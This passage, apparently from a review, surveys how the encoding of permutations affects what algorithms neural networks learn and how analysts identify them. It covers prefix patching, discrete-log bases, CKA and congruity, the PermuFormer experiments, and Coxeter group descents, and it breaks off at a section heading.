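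All three teams were right about something, which complicates comparisons between encodings. Two networks might share an algorithm when described in terms of "matrix representations" but have different ones when described neuron by neuron. An experimenter therefore has to choose the level of detail before looking for differences.

### Candidates that leave different signatures

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* shows how to compare a network with known algorithms without assuming that it follows any of them. Its models read a sequence of permutations and, after each one, output the product so far. The researchers described four candidate algorithms and worked out what results each should produce under two kinds of measurement.

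A *sequential* algorithm composes one more permutation in each layer. A *parallel* algorithm finds the whole product in a fixed number of layers regardless of the sequence's length, which is known to be possible for S_3. An *associative* algorithm uses the fact that (*ab*)(*cd*) = *abcd*. One layer composes neighbouring pairs, the next composes pairs of pairs, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. The *parity-associative* algorithm finds the parity of the product in a few layers and computes the rest associatively.

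The main measurement was *prefix patching*. The researchers ran the model on one of two sequences that differed only in the opening permutation. In a single layer, they replaced the activations at all positions up to a chosen point with those from the other sequence. If the final answer switched to the other sequence's answer, the information about the opening permutation had not yet moved past that point. They also trained linear probes to read the product and its parity in each layer.

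| Candidate | Prefix needed to switch the answer | Products a probe can read | Parity of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | One more per layer | Readable no earlier than the product |
| Parallel | Jumps to the whole sequence after a few layers | All, after a few layers | Readable after a few layers |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer | Readable no earlier than the product |
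| Parity-associative | Doubles for a partial switch; soon the whole sequence for a complete one | Doubles with each layer | Readable after a few layers |

The switch is only partial because the parity has already reached the end of the sequence. If the two sequences have products of opposite parity, patching a short prefix changes the rest of the answer but leaves the parity wrong.

The researchers trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations from S_3 and S_5. Every model they classified matched either the associative or the parity-associative signature, and the two measurements always agreed. Other evidence supported these classifications. Only the parity-associative models had attention heads that picked out odd permutations, and on sequences longer than those in training, they still got the parity right after they began to get the product wrong.

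Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different algorithms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity-associative one. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Training a model to predict parity before the main task made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm. Comparing encodings would therefore require measuring how often each algorithm appears over many training runs.

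The researchers stress that a model using an algorithm must show its signature, but the signature doesn't prove that the model uses that algorithm, since another might leave the same one. The method is therefore better at ruling candidates out. Some are easy to exclude. For example, a 12-layer model couldn't compose 100 permutations if it composed only one per layer. The method also depends on which candidates are considered. The researchers knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so a list taken from the literature would have left out one of the two algorithms that the models learned.

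### The analyst's choice of basis

The same weights can look disorderly or simple depending on how an analyst arranges them. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply numbers from 1 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers had previously found that such networks encode numbers as a few waves of different frequencies when trained on addition, but had found all frequencies when they studied multiplication, which suggested a more complicated algorithm.

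Nguyen's explanation is that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. For example, when divided by 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so every number from 1 to 6 appears once. The *discrete logarithm* of a number is the exponent that produces it: 2 for the number 2, 3 for the number 6, and 5 for the number 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their logarithms, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the number with logarithm 5. That number is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The same method works for 113, again with powers of 3.

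Nguyen measured the frequencies in the trained network's embedding table twice, with the rows in ordinary order and in order of discrete logarithm.

| Measure on the same network | Ordinary order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of frequencies (Gini coefficient: 0 is even, 1 is fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

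If α, β and γ are the logarithms of the two inputs and a candidate answer, the proposed algorithm scores the candidate by

$$\sum_k A_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{112}(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)\right),$$

where *k* runs over the four frequencies and each *A_k* is a positive weight. For the right answer, α + β − γ is 0 or 112, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the waves partly cancel. Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes and, for 113, with about 80 percent of random starts. The paper reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network depends on these four frequencies is less direct than the evidence that they are there.

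The arrangement comes from the task, not from the network, and the analyst chooses only which number's powers to use. A different choice just relabels the frequencies, so there is little risk of finding an arrangement that makes noise look orderly by trying enough of them.

Sometimes no single ordering of the numbers is enough. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied multiplication where the answer is the remainder after division by 165 (3 × 5 × 11). Multiplying by 5 can give the same result for different numbers, so the numbers don't all fit into one table of logarithms. Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers into eight classes according to which factors they share with 165 and reordered each class separately. A minority of the frequencies then accounted for more than 94 percent of the energy in every class large enough to analyze.

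An encoding can make a network easier to explain without changing the algorithm it learns. Suppose Nguyen had replaced every number by its discrete logarithm before training. This only renames the tokens, so by the earlier symmetry argument it wouldn't change what the network learns, but the standard analysis would have found the four frequencies immediately. An analyst could get the same benefit after training by reordering the rows. Before concluding that an encoding led to a simpler algorithm, an experimenter should therefore check that the difference remains when each network is analyzed in the basis that suits it best.

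### Several explanations that all fit

Even in a fixed basis, one network can have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. A program could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these use different intermediate steps.

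The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the search found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, an analyst could label the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their variables. It found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

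Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of perfect matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons available for each gate.

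These counts probably overstate how hard it is to identify the algorithm in a network that composes permutations. XOR has only four inputs (apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added), so few cases can rule out a wrong explanation. Composing two permutations of five items has 14,400 possible inputs. The circuit counts also include any part of the network that can do the task by itself, whether or not the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must cover the whole network or justify what it leaves out. But they doubt that simplicity alone can pick out one explanation, since a rival may need only one extra node.

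Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do so. A claim that lists and cycles lead to different algorithms needs more evidence. If an analyst finds patience sorting in one network and pair-by-pair comparison in another, each algorithm might still fit both networks. The analyst should therefore test every candidate algorithm on every network and report the failures as well as the successes.

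### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers can test their methods on networks built to run a known algorithm. Tracr, a compiler released by DeepMind researchers in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. The program then specifies how the network computes its answers as well as what the right answers are, so an analyst who reports a different algorithm has made a mistake.

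Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy because the compiler gives each variable its own directions in the activations, and the weights do nothing except run the program. The test networks in InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) are more like ordinary networks. Their training uses interchange interventions to make each part play its assigned role and to discourage the rest of the network from affecting the answer. The 84 transformers that Khan and colleagues gave to AI agents were of this kind.

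In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10 (or the reverse), and two look for duplicates by counting. They then used the method of Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 networks that implement each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate.

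Planted networks still differ from ordinary ones because a person chose their algorithm. Ordinary training can produce an algorithm nobody had thought of, or an irregular version of a known one, as in the networks with missing pairs that Wu and colleagues found. There is little reason to trust a method for identifying algorithms if it fails on planted networks. Even a method that succeeds on them may fail on ordinary networks, because the algorithms people write may be easier to recover than those that networks learn.

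### Do two networks share an algorithm?

To compare encodings, an experimenter might not need to identify either network's algorithm, only to find out whether they are the same. A common shortcut is to compare activations. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for two networks given the same set of inputs. First, we subtract each neuron's average activation. Then, for every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, we calculate the inner product of their activations, *K_ij* in one network and *L_ij* in the other. In its simplest, linear form, the score is

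$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if two networks arrange the inputs in the same way, up to overall size, and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, and rotating either network's activations doesn't change the result. CKA is convenient for comparing encodings because the same permutations, written as lists for one network and as cycles for the other, can serve as matching inputs.

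Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, however. Imagine three networks that receive permutations of five items, each with two neurons whose values depend on yes-or-no properties:

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | ±3: does 1 come before 2? | ±1: is the permutation even? |
| B | ±3: does 1 come before 2? | ±1: does 3 come before 4? |
| C | ±1: does 1 come before 2? | ±3: is the permutation even? |

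Networks A and C hold the same information, but their CKA is 18/82, or 0.22. Network B doesn't represent parity, yet its CKA with network A is 81/82, or 0.99. CKA depends mostly on the properties that account for the most variance, which may not be the ones that matter for the algorithm.

A feature can account for little of the variance in a trained network's activations and still be part of its computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report the value of one bit in a string and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the first, easier answer accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance preserved the first answer completely but reduced the second to chance.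 Both answers were equally part of the computation, since changing the activations along the right direction could flip either one without affecting the other.

The imbalance came partly from the order of learning. It shrank but didn't disappear when the networks learned the hard answer first. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, although some choices of architecture and training reversed them.

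They also measured the similarity of networks trained on different pairs of tasks, using a relative of CKA that compares distances between activations. Two networks that both computed parity (whether a sum is odd or even) scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that only copied bits. Parity is also one of the standard questions about permutations, so the reported CKA scores between permutation encodings could be misleading in the same way.

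Similarity scores still have some use. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that networks that look alike because of easy features do share some of their computations. But an analyst may miss the harder parts, especially without knowing in advance what to look for.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to make similarity more informative by giving it a baseline. They produce variants of each network that keep its algorithm, usually by altering parts that don't affect its answers. Then they ask whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should win only about half the time. Over *n* rounds, let *s* be the number of wins for the variants, counting both networks, so that *s*/*n* lies between 0 and 2. Their score, *congruity*, is

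$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

It is 1 when the variants win half the time and 0 when they always win.

On the 600 planted networks, congruity was high for pairs with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related. Sun and Toneva then tried it on language models that fill in a missing name in a sentence. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

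The method requires variants of each network, and to make them for an ordinary network, the analyst must already know which parts don't affect the answers. These variants may also stay much closer to the original than a network trained from a new random start would, even one that had learned the same algorithm, which would make congruity too low. Networks with different encodings are harder to compare because they might handle their inputs differently at first and then run the same algorithm. Comparing several layers separately could reveal this. Sun and Toneva's permutation networks all received ordinary lists, so their results don't show how well congruity works across encodings.

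## What have experiments with permutation encodings found?

The three studies that bear most directly on the question come from overlapping teams. Henry Kvinge, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, worked on all three, and Sarah Scullen and Helen Jenne on two. The earliest study examined how well networks learn from different encodings, and the two from 2026 also examined the networks' internal workings.

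### A separate network for each encoding

*Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations* trained a separate network for each combination of encoding and task. A network's performance with a given encoding can change significantly with the number of training examples and the architecture. With enough examples, though, the networks learned most tasks regardless of encoding. A statement such as "Lehmer codes are easier than lists" is therefore incomplete unless it names the task, the architecture and the amount of data.

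Accuracy figures from a later experiment by Kvinge show the same trend. The task was to decide whether a permutation of nine items avoids the pattern 231. A permutation avoids this pattern if it has no three entries, read from left to right, with the largest in the middle and the smallest last. For example, 31254 avoids the pattern, but 23154 contains it in the entries 2, 3 and 1. With 241 training examples, a transformer's average accuracy ranged from 83.4 percent with cycle notation to 94.8 percent with inversion vectors. A simple MLP's accuracy stayed close to 50 percent with every encoding, no better than guessing. When Kvinge enlarged the training set, all the models became nearly perfect.

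Differences in accuracy that disappear with more data reflect how quickly networks learn. These differences usually do disappear, so an analyst can compare a network trained on lists with one trained on cycles without having to allow for one being less accurate.

Scullen and colleagues compared permutation encodings in small transformers and found that the results depended on the task. Networks trained to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence learned similar internal computations from different encodings. Networks trained to compute other statistics varied more, and some used algorithms specific to their encoding. This is the most direct evidence so far that the way a permutation is written can change the algorithm a network learns.

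How surprising the convergence is depends on which encodings are compared. With one-line notation or the Lehmer code, the network must do most of the computation needed to find an increasing subsequence, so it would not be surprising if networks processed the two similarly. With an RSK pair, the network has hardly anything to compute, because the length of the longest increasing subsequence is the length of the first row of either tableau.

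Networks that share an encoding can still learn different algorithms. Gatmiry, Henry and Su (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort sequences of a fixed length. All the networks reached a loss near zero, but they learned one of two algorithms depending on their starting weights. One algorithm doesn't use the second attention layer to sort. The other uses both layers, and the second narrows its search with information gathered by the first. Only networks that learned this second algorithm could sort sequences longer than those they were trained on. On the related task of finding the smallest item, networks also learned two types of solution, but the type that used both layers did worse on longer sequences.

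Suppose a network were equally likely to learn either of these two algorithms, whatever the encoding. If an experimenter trained three networks on lists and three on Lehmer codes, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all the list networks learned one algorithm and all the Lehmer networks learned the other. An experimenter who tried many tasks and encodings would probably see a few such splits by chance.

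### One network for all six encodings

Kvinge trained a single network, PermuFormer, on every encoding and task. The 306 tasks consist of 30 translations from one encoding to another, 32 statistics to compute from each of the six encodings, and 84 operations and comparisons, such as composing two permutations. Each of these three groups supplied about a third of the training examples. An answer counts as correct only if every token matches. On a sample of 150 questions, PermuFormer was correct on all those about permutations of five or eight items and on 92 percent of those about permutations of 11.

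RSK pairs were the hardest encoding in every family of tasks, especially for algebraic operations. Kvinge points out that a mathematician would also find them an unnatural choice for most of these tasks. However, RSK pairs and reduced words also use the most tokens, so the length of the encoding may be part of the problem. Finding a permutation's length and finding its longest increasing subsequences were among the harder tasks, except when the encoding nearly contained the answer, as a reduced word does for length and an RSK pair does for increasing subsequences.

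PermuFormer learned the translations fastest, even though some of them, such as turning an RSK pair into a reduced word, take many steps. Early versions did poorly on parity, whose answer is a single token. Kvinge conjectures that a long answer lets the network spread its computation over many tokens. To allow this for tasks with short answers, Kvinge trained the network to write an intermediate result, which the paper calls a *witness*, before the answer.

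| Task | What PermuFormer writes first | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A reduced word | Count its letters |
| Number of inversions | The inversion vector | Add its entries |
| Parity | The length | Check whether it is odd |
| Number of cycles | The sizes of the cycles | Count them |
| Length of the longest increasing subsequence | The RSK shape | Take the first number |
| Is the permutation its own inverse? | The inverse | Compare it with the input |

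Performance on the difficult statistics improved substantially with these intermediate results. However, several of them are themselves encodings, or large parts of one. To find the length of a permutation given as a list, PermuFormer first translates the list into a reduced word, then counts the letters. It does the same when given an RSK pair or a set of cycles. Kvinge chose these intermediate forms, so the network could not develop its own. Researchers can use PermuFormer to study how a network gets from different encodings to a prescribed intermediate form, but it is less suitable for finding out which algorithm each encoding would lead to without one.

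PermuFormer's training on translation has a similar effect. It includes hundreds of thousands of examples of converting cycles to lists, whereas training only on cycles does not particularly encourage a network to learn how to produce a list.

### The same architecture trained from scratch

Kvinge also trained PermuFormer's architecture from random weights on one new task and one encoding at a time. These networks had not been trained to translate between encodings, and their results are the clearest published numbers on how much an encoding can matter.

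One task was to predict *mHeight*, a statistic that other mathematicians used in proving a conjecture about permutations. It is based on the pattern 3412, which is any four entries that, read from left to right, have the same relative order as 3, 4, 1 and 2. Kvinge's paper defines mHeight as the largest difference between the first and last entries of any such pattern, so the permutation 3412 has an mHeight of 3 − 2 = 1. The training set had 12,159 permutations of nine items. A third had no such pattern, a third had an mHeight of 1 and a third had an mHeight of 2, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

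The other task came from research on *Schubert polynomials*. Each permutation has one of these polynomials, and the product of any two is a sum of others with whole-number coefficients. The network received three permutations and had to predict the coefficient of the third one's polynomial in the product of the first two polynomials. Mathematicians don't know a general formula for this coefficient. The training and test data contained 103,139 examples. Always giving one of the two most common answers would be right 38 percent of the time.

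The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. "Pretrained" means that Kvinge started from PermuFormer's weights instead of random ones.

| Encoding | mHeight, from scratch | mHeight, pretrained | Schubert, from scratch | Schubert, pretrained | Schubert, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line notation | 98.9% | 95.4% | 65.4% | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| Cycle notation | 55.2% | 85.2% | 79.1% | 84.4% | 79.3% |
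| Inversion vector | 91.8% | 96.4% | 66.3% | 93.5% | 83.8% |
| Reduced word | 73.3% | 92.7% | 82.9% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| RSK pair | 64.1% | 92.2% | 61.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| Lehmer code | 92.3% | 94.9% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 90.9% |

On mHeight, the transformer trained from scratch was 43.7 percentage points more accurate with lists than with cycles. The 95 percent confidence intervals are ±1.3 points for lists and ±3.1 points for cycles, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It also makes sense that lists did better, because the definition of mHeight refers to entries in a list, and someone given cycles would normally write out the list first.

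On the Schubert task, the same architecture scored 13.7 points higher with cycles than with lists, so neither encoding is better for transformers on every task. The number to be predicted can be nonzero only if the lengths of the first two permutations add up to the length of the third, and reduced words make those lengths easy to see. That might help explain the high score for reduced words, but it doesn't explain the score for cycles.

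The architecture also mattered. With Lehmer codes, the MLP reached 90.9 percent on the Schubert task, while the transformer reached only 62.9 percent. Some of the MLP's results varied widely between runs, with confidence intervals of ±28 points for lists and ±31 points for inversion vectors. Variation this large could hide a considerable effect of the encoding or be mistaken for one.

Pretraining reduced the gap between lists and cycles on mHeight from 43.7 points to 10.2. PermuFormer had already trained on converting cycles to lists and on detecting the pattern 3412, so it had less left to learn. Kvinge also tried logistic regression, a simple linear model, on the encoded permutations together with all the statistics that PermuFormer had learned to compute. Its accuracy on mHeight was between 82.1 and 86.6 percent for every encoding, so the choice of encoding made little difference when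 the model was given those statistics directly.

These results concern accuracy, so they are hard to use in a study of interpretability. A network that is right 55 percent of the time hasn't learned an algorithm that solves the task, so comparing its interpretability with that of a network that is right 99 percent of the time would be misleading. If the first network were harder to explain, that might be because it relies on a collection of partly successful rules.

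### When an answer becomes readable

To see when PermuFormer arrives at an answer, Kvinge trained linear probes on its activations at five stages: the end of the question, the start of the intermediate result, the intermediate result, the end of that result, and the point just before the answer. Each layer and stage had its own probe, trained on about 1,700 examples and tested on over 400. For numerical answers, the score was *R²*, the share of the variation in the answers that the probe predicts.

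With cycle notation, probes could accurately read the number of cycles at the end of the question, before PermuFormer had written anything, but with the other encodings they could do so only much later. Probes could also read the length of the longest increasing subsequence early with RSK pairs, and later with other encodings. Kvinge concludes that PermuFormer, like a person, takes advantage of what an encoding makes easy.

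The late readings are hard to interpret because PermuFormer has already written down the sizes of the cycles as intermediate results. Counting them is then trivial, and a probe may only be reading what the network has just written. The early readings could also have a simpler explanation, since a probe could count the bracket pairs using only the sum of the input's embeddings. Running the same probes on an untrained network would show how much of the early success comes from the input alone.

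Both examples are also in cells marked "Read" in the earlier table, so they mainly show that an encoding can reduce how much a network has to compute.

Kvinge's probes covered parity, the fairer test suggested earlier, but the published comparison of parity with length averages over the encodings. Length was linearly readable at the end of the question, while parity became so only after PermuFormer had begun to write its intermediate result. This delay may seem surprising, since a permutation is odd exactly when its length is odd. Kvinge suggests that parity may be present earlier in a nonlinear form, or that the network may need several rounds of generation to compute a function so sensitive to small changes in its input.

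There is also a statistical reason to expect this result. Every question begins with a token for the number of items, and permutations of more items tend to have many more inversions. Kvinge sampled the training data with equal numbers of permutations of each size from 2 to 11, and in such a collection size alone accounts for about 85 percent of the variance in length. Even a probe with an R² of 0.98 would have a typical error there of about 1.4 inversions, which is too large to tell odd from even. A high score for length therefore doesn't show that the network has counted the inversions exactly. PermuFormer's intermediate result for parity is the length, written as a single token, after which the network only has to distinguish odd number tokens from even ones.

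Permutation size is much less of a problem for the cycle count, since it accounts for only about 19 percent of the count's variance in the same collection. Size is also equally available with every encoding, so it can't explain why the number of cycles is readable so much earlier from cycle notation.

### Do the encodings converge inside the network?

If PermuFormer translated every encoding into one internal form, its activations for the list 31254 and for the cycles (1 3 2)(4 5) should become similar at some point. Kvinge tested this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score from the previous section. The experiment used 100 examples with permutations of nine items, each written in all six encodings. It compared activations in the sixth of the network's 12 layers at the first generated token. For four tasks, Kvinge reports how similar the activations for the other five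 encodings were to those for one-line notation.

One of these tasks was *Bruhat comparison*. A permutation comes before another in Bruhat order if deleting letters from a reduced word of the second can produce a reduced word of the first. For example, deleting s1 from s2 s1 s4 leaves s2 s4, so 13254 comes before 31254. On this task, every other encoding had a CKA close to 1 with one-line notation. On another task, multiplying a permutation by a swap of two neighbours, every CKA was below 0.5.

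The encodings most similar to one-line notation also changed with the task. For inverses, they were the Lehmer code, the inversion vector and the reduced word. For the commutator σ⁻¹τ⁻¹στ, which combines two permutations and their inverses, they were the Lehmer code and cycle notation. For multiplication by a swap, the reduced word was the most similar, although its similarity was still below 0.5.

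Kvinge concludes that PermuFormer doesn't use a single internal form for permutations in all tasks, and conjectures that it has different forms for different tasks, some of which are shared between encodings. The low scores are good evidence that there is no single form. The high scores for Bruhat comparison are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, because the answer to that task is yes or no whichever encoding the question uses. If the activations mostly reflect the answer by the time the network starts to write, they will look alike even if the network reached the answer in different ways. By contrast, when PermuFormer multiplies a permutation by a swap, it has to write another permutation in the question's encoding, so the activations must differ at some stage to produce different tokens.

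Kvinge took this problem into account in another part of the analysis, which used UMAP to draw high-dimensional data as a flat map. UMAP tries to keep neighbouring points together. The maps show activations for the task of finding inverses, which Kvinge chose because an answer shared across encodings could have hidden the differences between them. The permutations formed a handful of large groups with one-line notation, many small fragments with reduced words, and seven neat clusters with Lehmer codes. In each map, permutations of similar length tended to be close together, but neither length nor any other property Kvinge examined explained the large groups. Kvinge warns that UMAP can produce striking shapes that mean little, so the maps are best treated as a reason to look for encoding-specific methods of inversion.

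High CKA scores also call for caution because standard CKA tends to be too high when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. PermuFormer's activations have 768 dimensions, and two sets of random noise with that many dimensions and 100 inputs would score about 0.88. Activations in trained networks usually vary in far fewer directions, which reduces this bias, and the scores below 0.5 show that it can't be this severe on every task. An analyst could measure the bias by shuffling the permutations in one encoding, so that they no longer match those in the other, and recalculating the score.

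### Smaller choices within one encoding

The same encoding can be presented to a network in different ways, and this choice can matter as much as the choice between encodings. Langer (2026), in *RSK Transformer*, trained a network with 1.2 million weights to turn RSK pairs back into permutations. Langer labelled each number with its row, its column and the table it came from, instead of writing the two tables as a string with brackets. After training on 500,000 permutations of ten items, about 14 percent of all such permutations, the network got all 50,000 test permutations right. With 15 items, accuracy was 99.99 percent.

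Langer then changed the labels and trained the network again on ten items.

| Labels on each number | Permutations recovered |
|---|---|
| Row, column and table | 100.00% |
| Column and table | 100.00% |
| Row and table | 99.99% |
| Place in a single sequence, and table | 72.38% |
| Row and column only | 5.79% |
| Table only | 0.00% |

Langer takes the drop to 72 percent as evidence that the network needs the two-dimensional structure of the tables. But part of the drop may occur because a single sequence doesn't show where the rows end. The permutation 123 has the single row 1 2 3 in both of its tables, and 132 has the rows 1 2 and 3 in both. Without row breaks, no network could tell them apart. Removing the table labels loses even more information. Exchanging the two tables gives the inverse permutation, so without labels the network can't distinguish a permutation from its inverse. These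 variants therefore contain less information than the original, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the same information has become harder to use.

PermuFormer received the tables as nested lists in a long string of tokens. The success with full labels suggests that some of PermuFormer's difficulty with RSK pairs might come from that format rather than from the RSK encoding itself, although Langer's network had only one task to learn.

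Langer also examined the trained network with *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One prominent family of features detects the order in which the RSK procedure inserted the numbers, and another locates the entry in Q that belongs to a particular step. The textbook method for reversing the procedure would need both. Sparse autoencoders come closer to reverse engineering than probes do, because the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. But testing whether the labels made the network easier to interpret would require analyzing another network that solves the task equally well with different labels.

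### From small permutations to large ones

A network that has learned a general algorithm should handle larger permutations than those it trained on. *Learning the symmetric group* tested this by giving a network a word, in which each letter swaps two items, and having it write the resulting permutation in one-line notation. The paper used two alphabets, one whose letters can swap any two items and one whose letters swap only neighbours, as in a reduced word.

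The researchers trained the network on words that move at most ten items and tested it on words that could move many more. To make sure every letter appeared in training, they relabelled each word for ten items with ten numbers chosen at random from the full range. With swaps of any two items, the network reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on permutations of 25. With swaps of neighbours, it did about equally well on permutations of 16.

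The second alphabet needed a different training method. When the researchers used a single window of ten neighbouring items within the larger permutation for each word, the network performed poorly on the full task. Their explanation is that the network could solve the training examples by finding the window and then solving a ten-item problem. They had to split the ten items into several windows of at least three items each, placed at random and sometimes overlapping. Words in this alphabet are also much longer, with 120 letters for 16 items, compared with 24 letters for 25 items in the other.

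The near-perfect results suggest a general algorithm, but the researchers leave open whether the networks learned one. They analyzed the networks' internal workings only by comparing embeddings. The alphabet for swaps of any two items has separate tokens for "swap 3 and 7" and "swap 7 and 3", which mean the same thing, and the network learned the same embedding for both. The researchers left some other patterns unexplained, including a block structure in the position embeddings that didn't always appear with other sizes of permutation. They also stress that the two alphabets should be treated as different problems, so the study can't show which one makes an algorithm easier to learn or explain.

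### Readable outputs and readable algorithms

An encoding can also make outputs easier to interpret, even if the model's algorithm remains obscure. *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations* studies models that generate permutations and can fill in several entries at once, each independently of the others. In one-line notation, independent choices can produce repeated values, such as 11 or 22 instead of 12 or 21. A model that fills in the whole list in one step can avoid this only by producing the same permutation every time. With a Lehmer code, every combination of allowed digits encodes a valid permutation, so the model can choose all the digits at once and still produce different permutations.

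The digits can also have a simple meaning. In the *Mallows model*, a standard way to describe rankings, each additional inversion multiplies a permutation's probability by the same factor *q*. Since the digits of the Lehmer code add up to the number of inversions, the probability splits into one factor for each digit:

$$P(\sigma)\propto q^{\text{inversions}(\sigma)}=q^{c_1}q^{c_2}\cdots q^{c_n}.$$

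For 31254, with the code (2,0,0,1,0), this is *q*² × *q* = *q*³. This pattern is immediately visible in the probabilities a model assigns to each digit.

None of the experiments with permutation encodings set out to measure how easily people can work out a network's algorithm. The PermuFormer analysis relies on probes, maps and similarity scores, without interventions to test which activations the network uses. Scullen and colleagues did ablate attention heads, and the encoding-specific algorithms they found are the best reason to think that a comparison of interpretability would show a difference. To find out, analysts would have to compare how large, how provable or how quickly recoverable the algorithms are in networks that solve the same task equally well from different encodings.

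## Does a unique written form for each object make a network easier to explain?

Most permutations have several reduced words, and Kvinge's conversion program always picks the same one for a given permutation. An encoding is *unique* if each object has exactly one written form and *redundant* if objects can have more than one. A network trained on a redundant encoding has to learn that different inputs can mean the same thing, which might complicate its algorithm, but it also can't rely on features specific to one form. Grigsby and colleagues trained the same small transformer on redundant and unique forms, and the network trained on the unique form led them to two theorems.

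### One symmetry, many words

The objects are symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for reflections in the lines along the three sides of one triangle, and a *word* such as 12132 stands for a series of these reflections. The symmetries that such words produce form a *Coxeter group*, a type of group generated by reflections. This one is infinite because the tiling never ends.

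As with words made of swaps, two identical letters in a row cancel out, and patterns like 121 and 212 are interchangeable, though here this works for any two different letters. Replacing 121 with 212 in 12132 gives 21232, and replacing 232 with 323 in that word gives 21323. These three are the shortest words for the same symmetry, and its *ShortLex form* is the one that comes first in dictionary order, 12132.

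A *left descent* of a symmetry is a letter that can begin one of its shortest words, and a *right descent* is a letter that can end one. The symmetry 12132 has left descents 1 and 2, and right descents 2 and 3. The network receives only one word for each symmetry, so it has to compute which letters begin or end the other shortest words.

### Accuracy on three kinds of word

The transformer is the one-layer, four-head network described earlier, with about 800,000 weights. It has a causal mask, and at each position it outputs the descents of the part of the word read so far. The table shows the main experiments on left descents.

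| Words | Number | Length | Share used for training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 10 | 40% | Falls from length 5 |
| No letter twice in a row | 2,000 | 10 | 40% | Falls from length 8 |
| ShortLex | 1,998 | Up to 36 | 30% | Near 100% throughout |

Grigsby and colleagues call the words in the middle row "reduced", but some of them can be shortened. For example, 1212 becomes 2122 after a flip, and deleting 22 leaves 21.

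They conclude that the quality and consistency of the data mattered more than anything else. Another likely factor is how many beginnings each kind of word can have. There are 243 possible five-letter beginnings for random words, 48 for words without adjacent repeats, and 15 for ShortLex words. At ten letters, the numbers are 59,049, 1,536 and 30. A sample of 800 random training words should include about 96 percent of the possible five-letter beginnings but only 67 percent of the six-letter ones. A sample of 800 words without adjacent repeats should include about 98 percent of the seven-letter beginnings and 88 percent of the eight-letter ones. Accuracy began to fall at about the length where test words stopped sharing beginnings with training words, which suggests that these networks had mostly memorized beginnings.

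This problem hardly arose for the ShortLex network. Only 2 percent of the beginnings in its test set were new, all of them longer than 26 letters, and it got them all right. Two further runs had a larger share of new beginnings. In one, 12.4 percent of the test beginnings were new, and the network got 99.3 percent of those right. (The paper describes the split as 90/10, and the counts imply that the larger share was for testing.) In the other, the network trained on all 63 ShortLex words of up to six letters and 136 longer ones. It made no mistakes on the 16.3 percent of test beginnings that were new. So the ShortLex networks had learned more than a list of whole words.

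### From attention patterns to theorems

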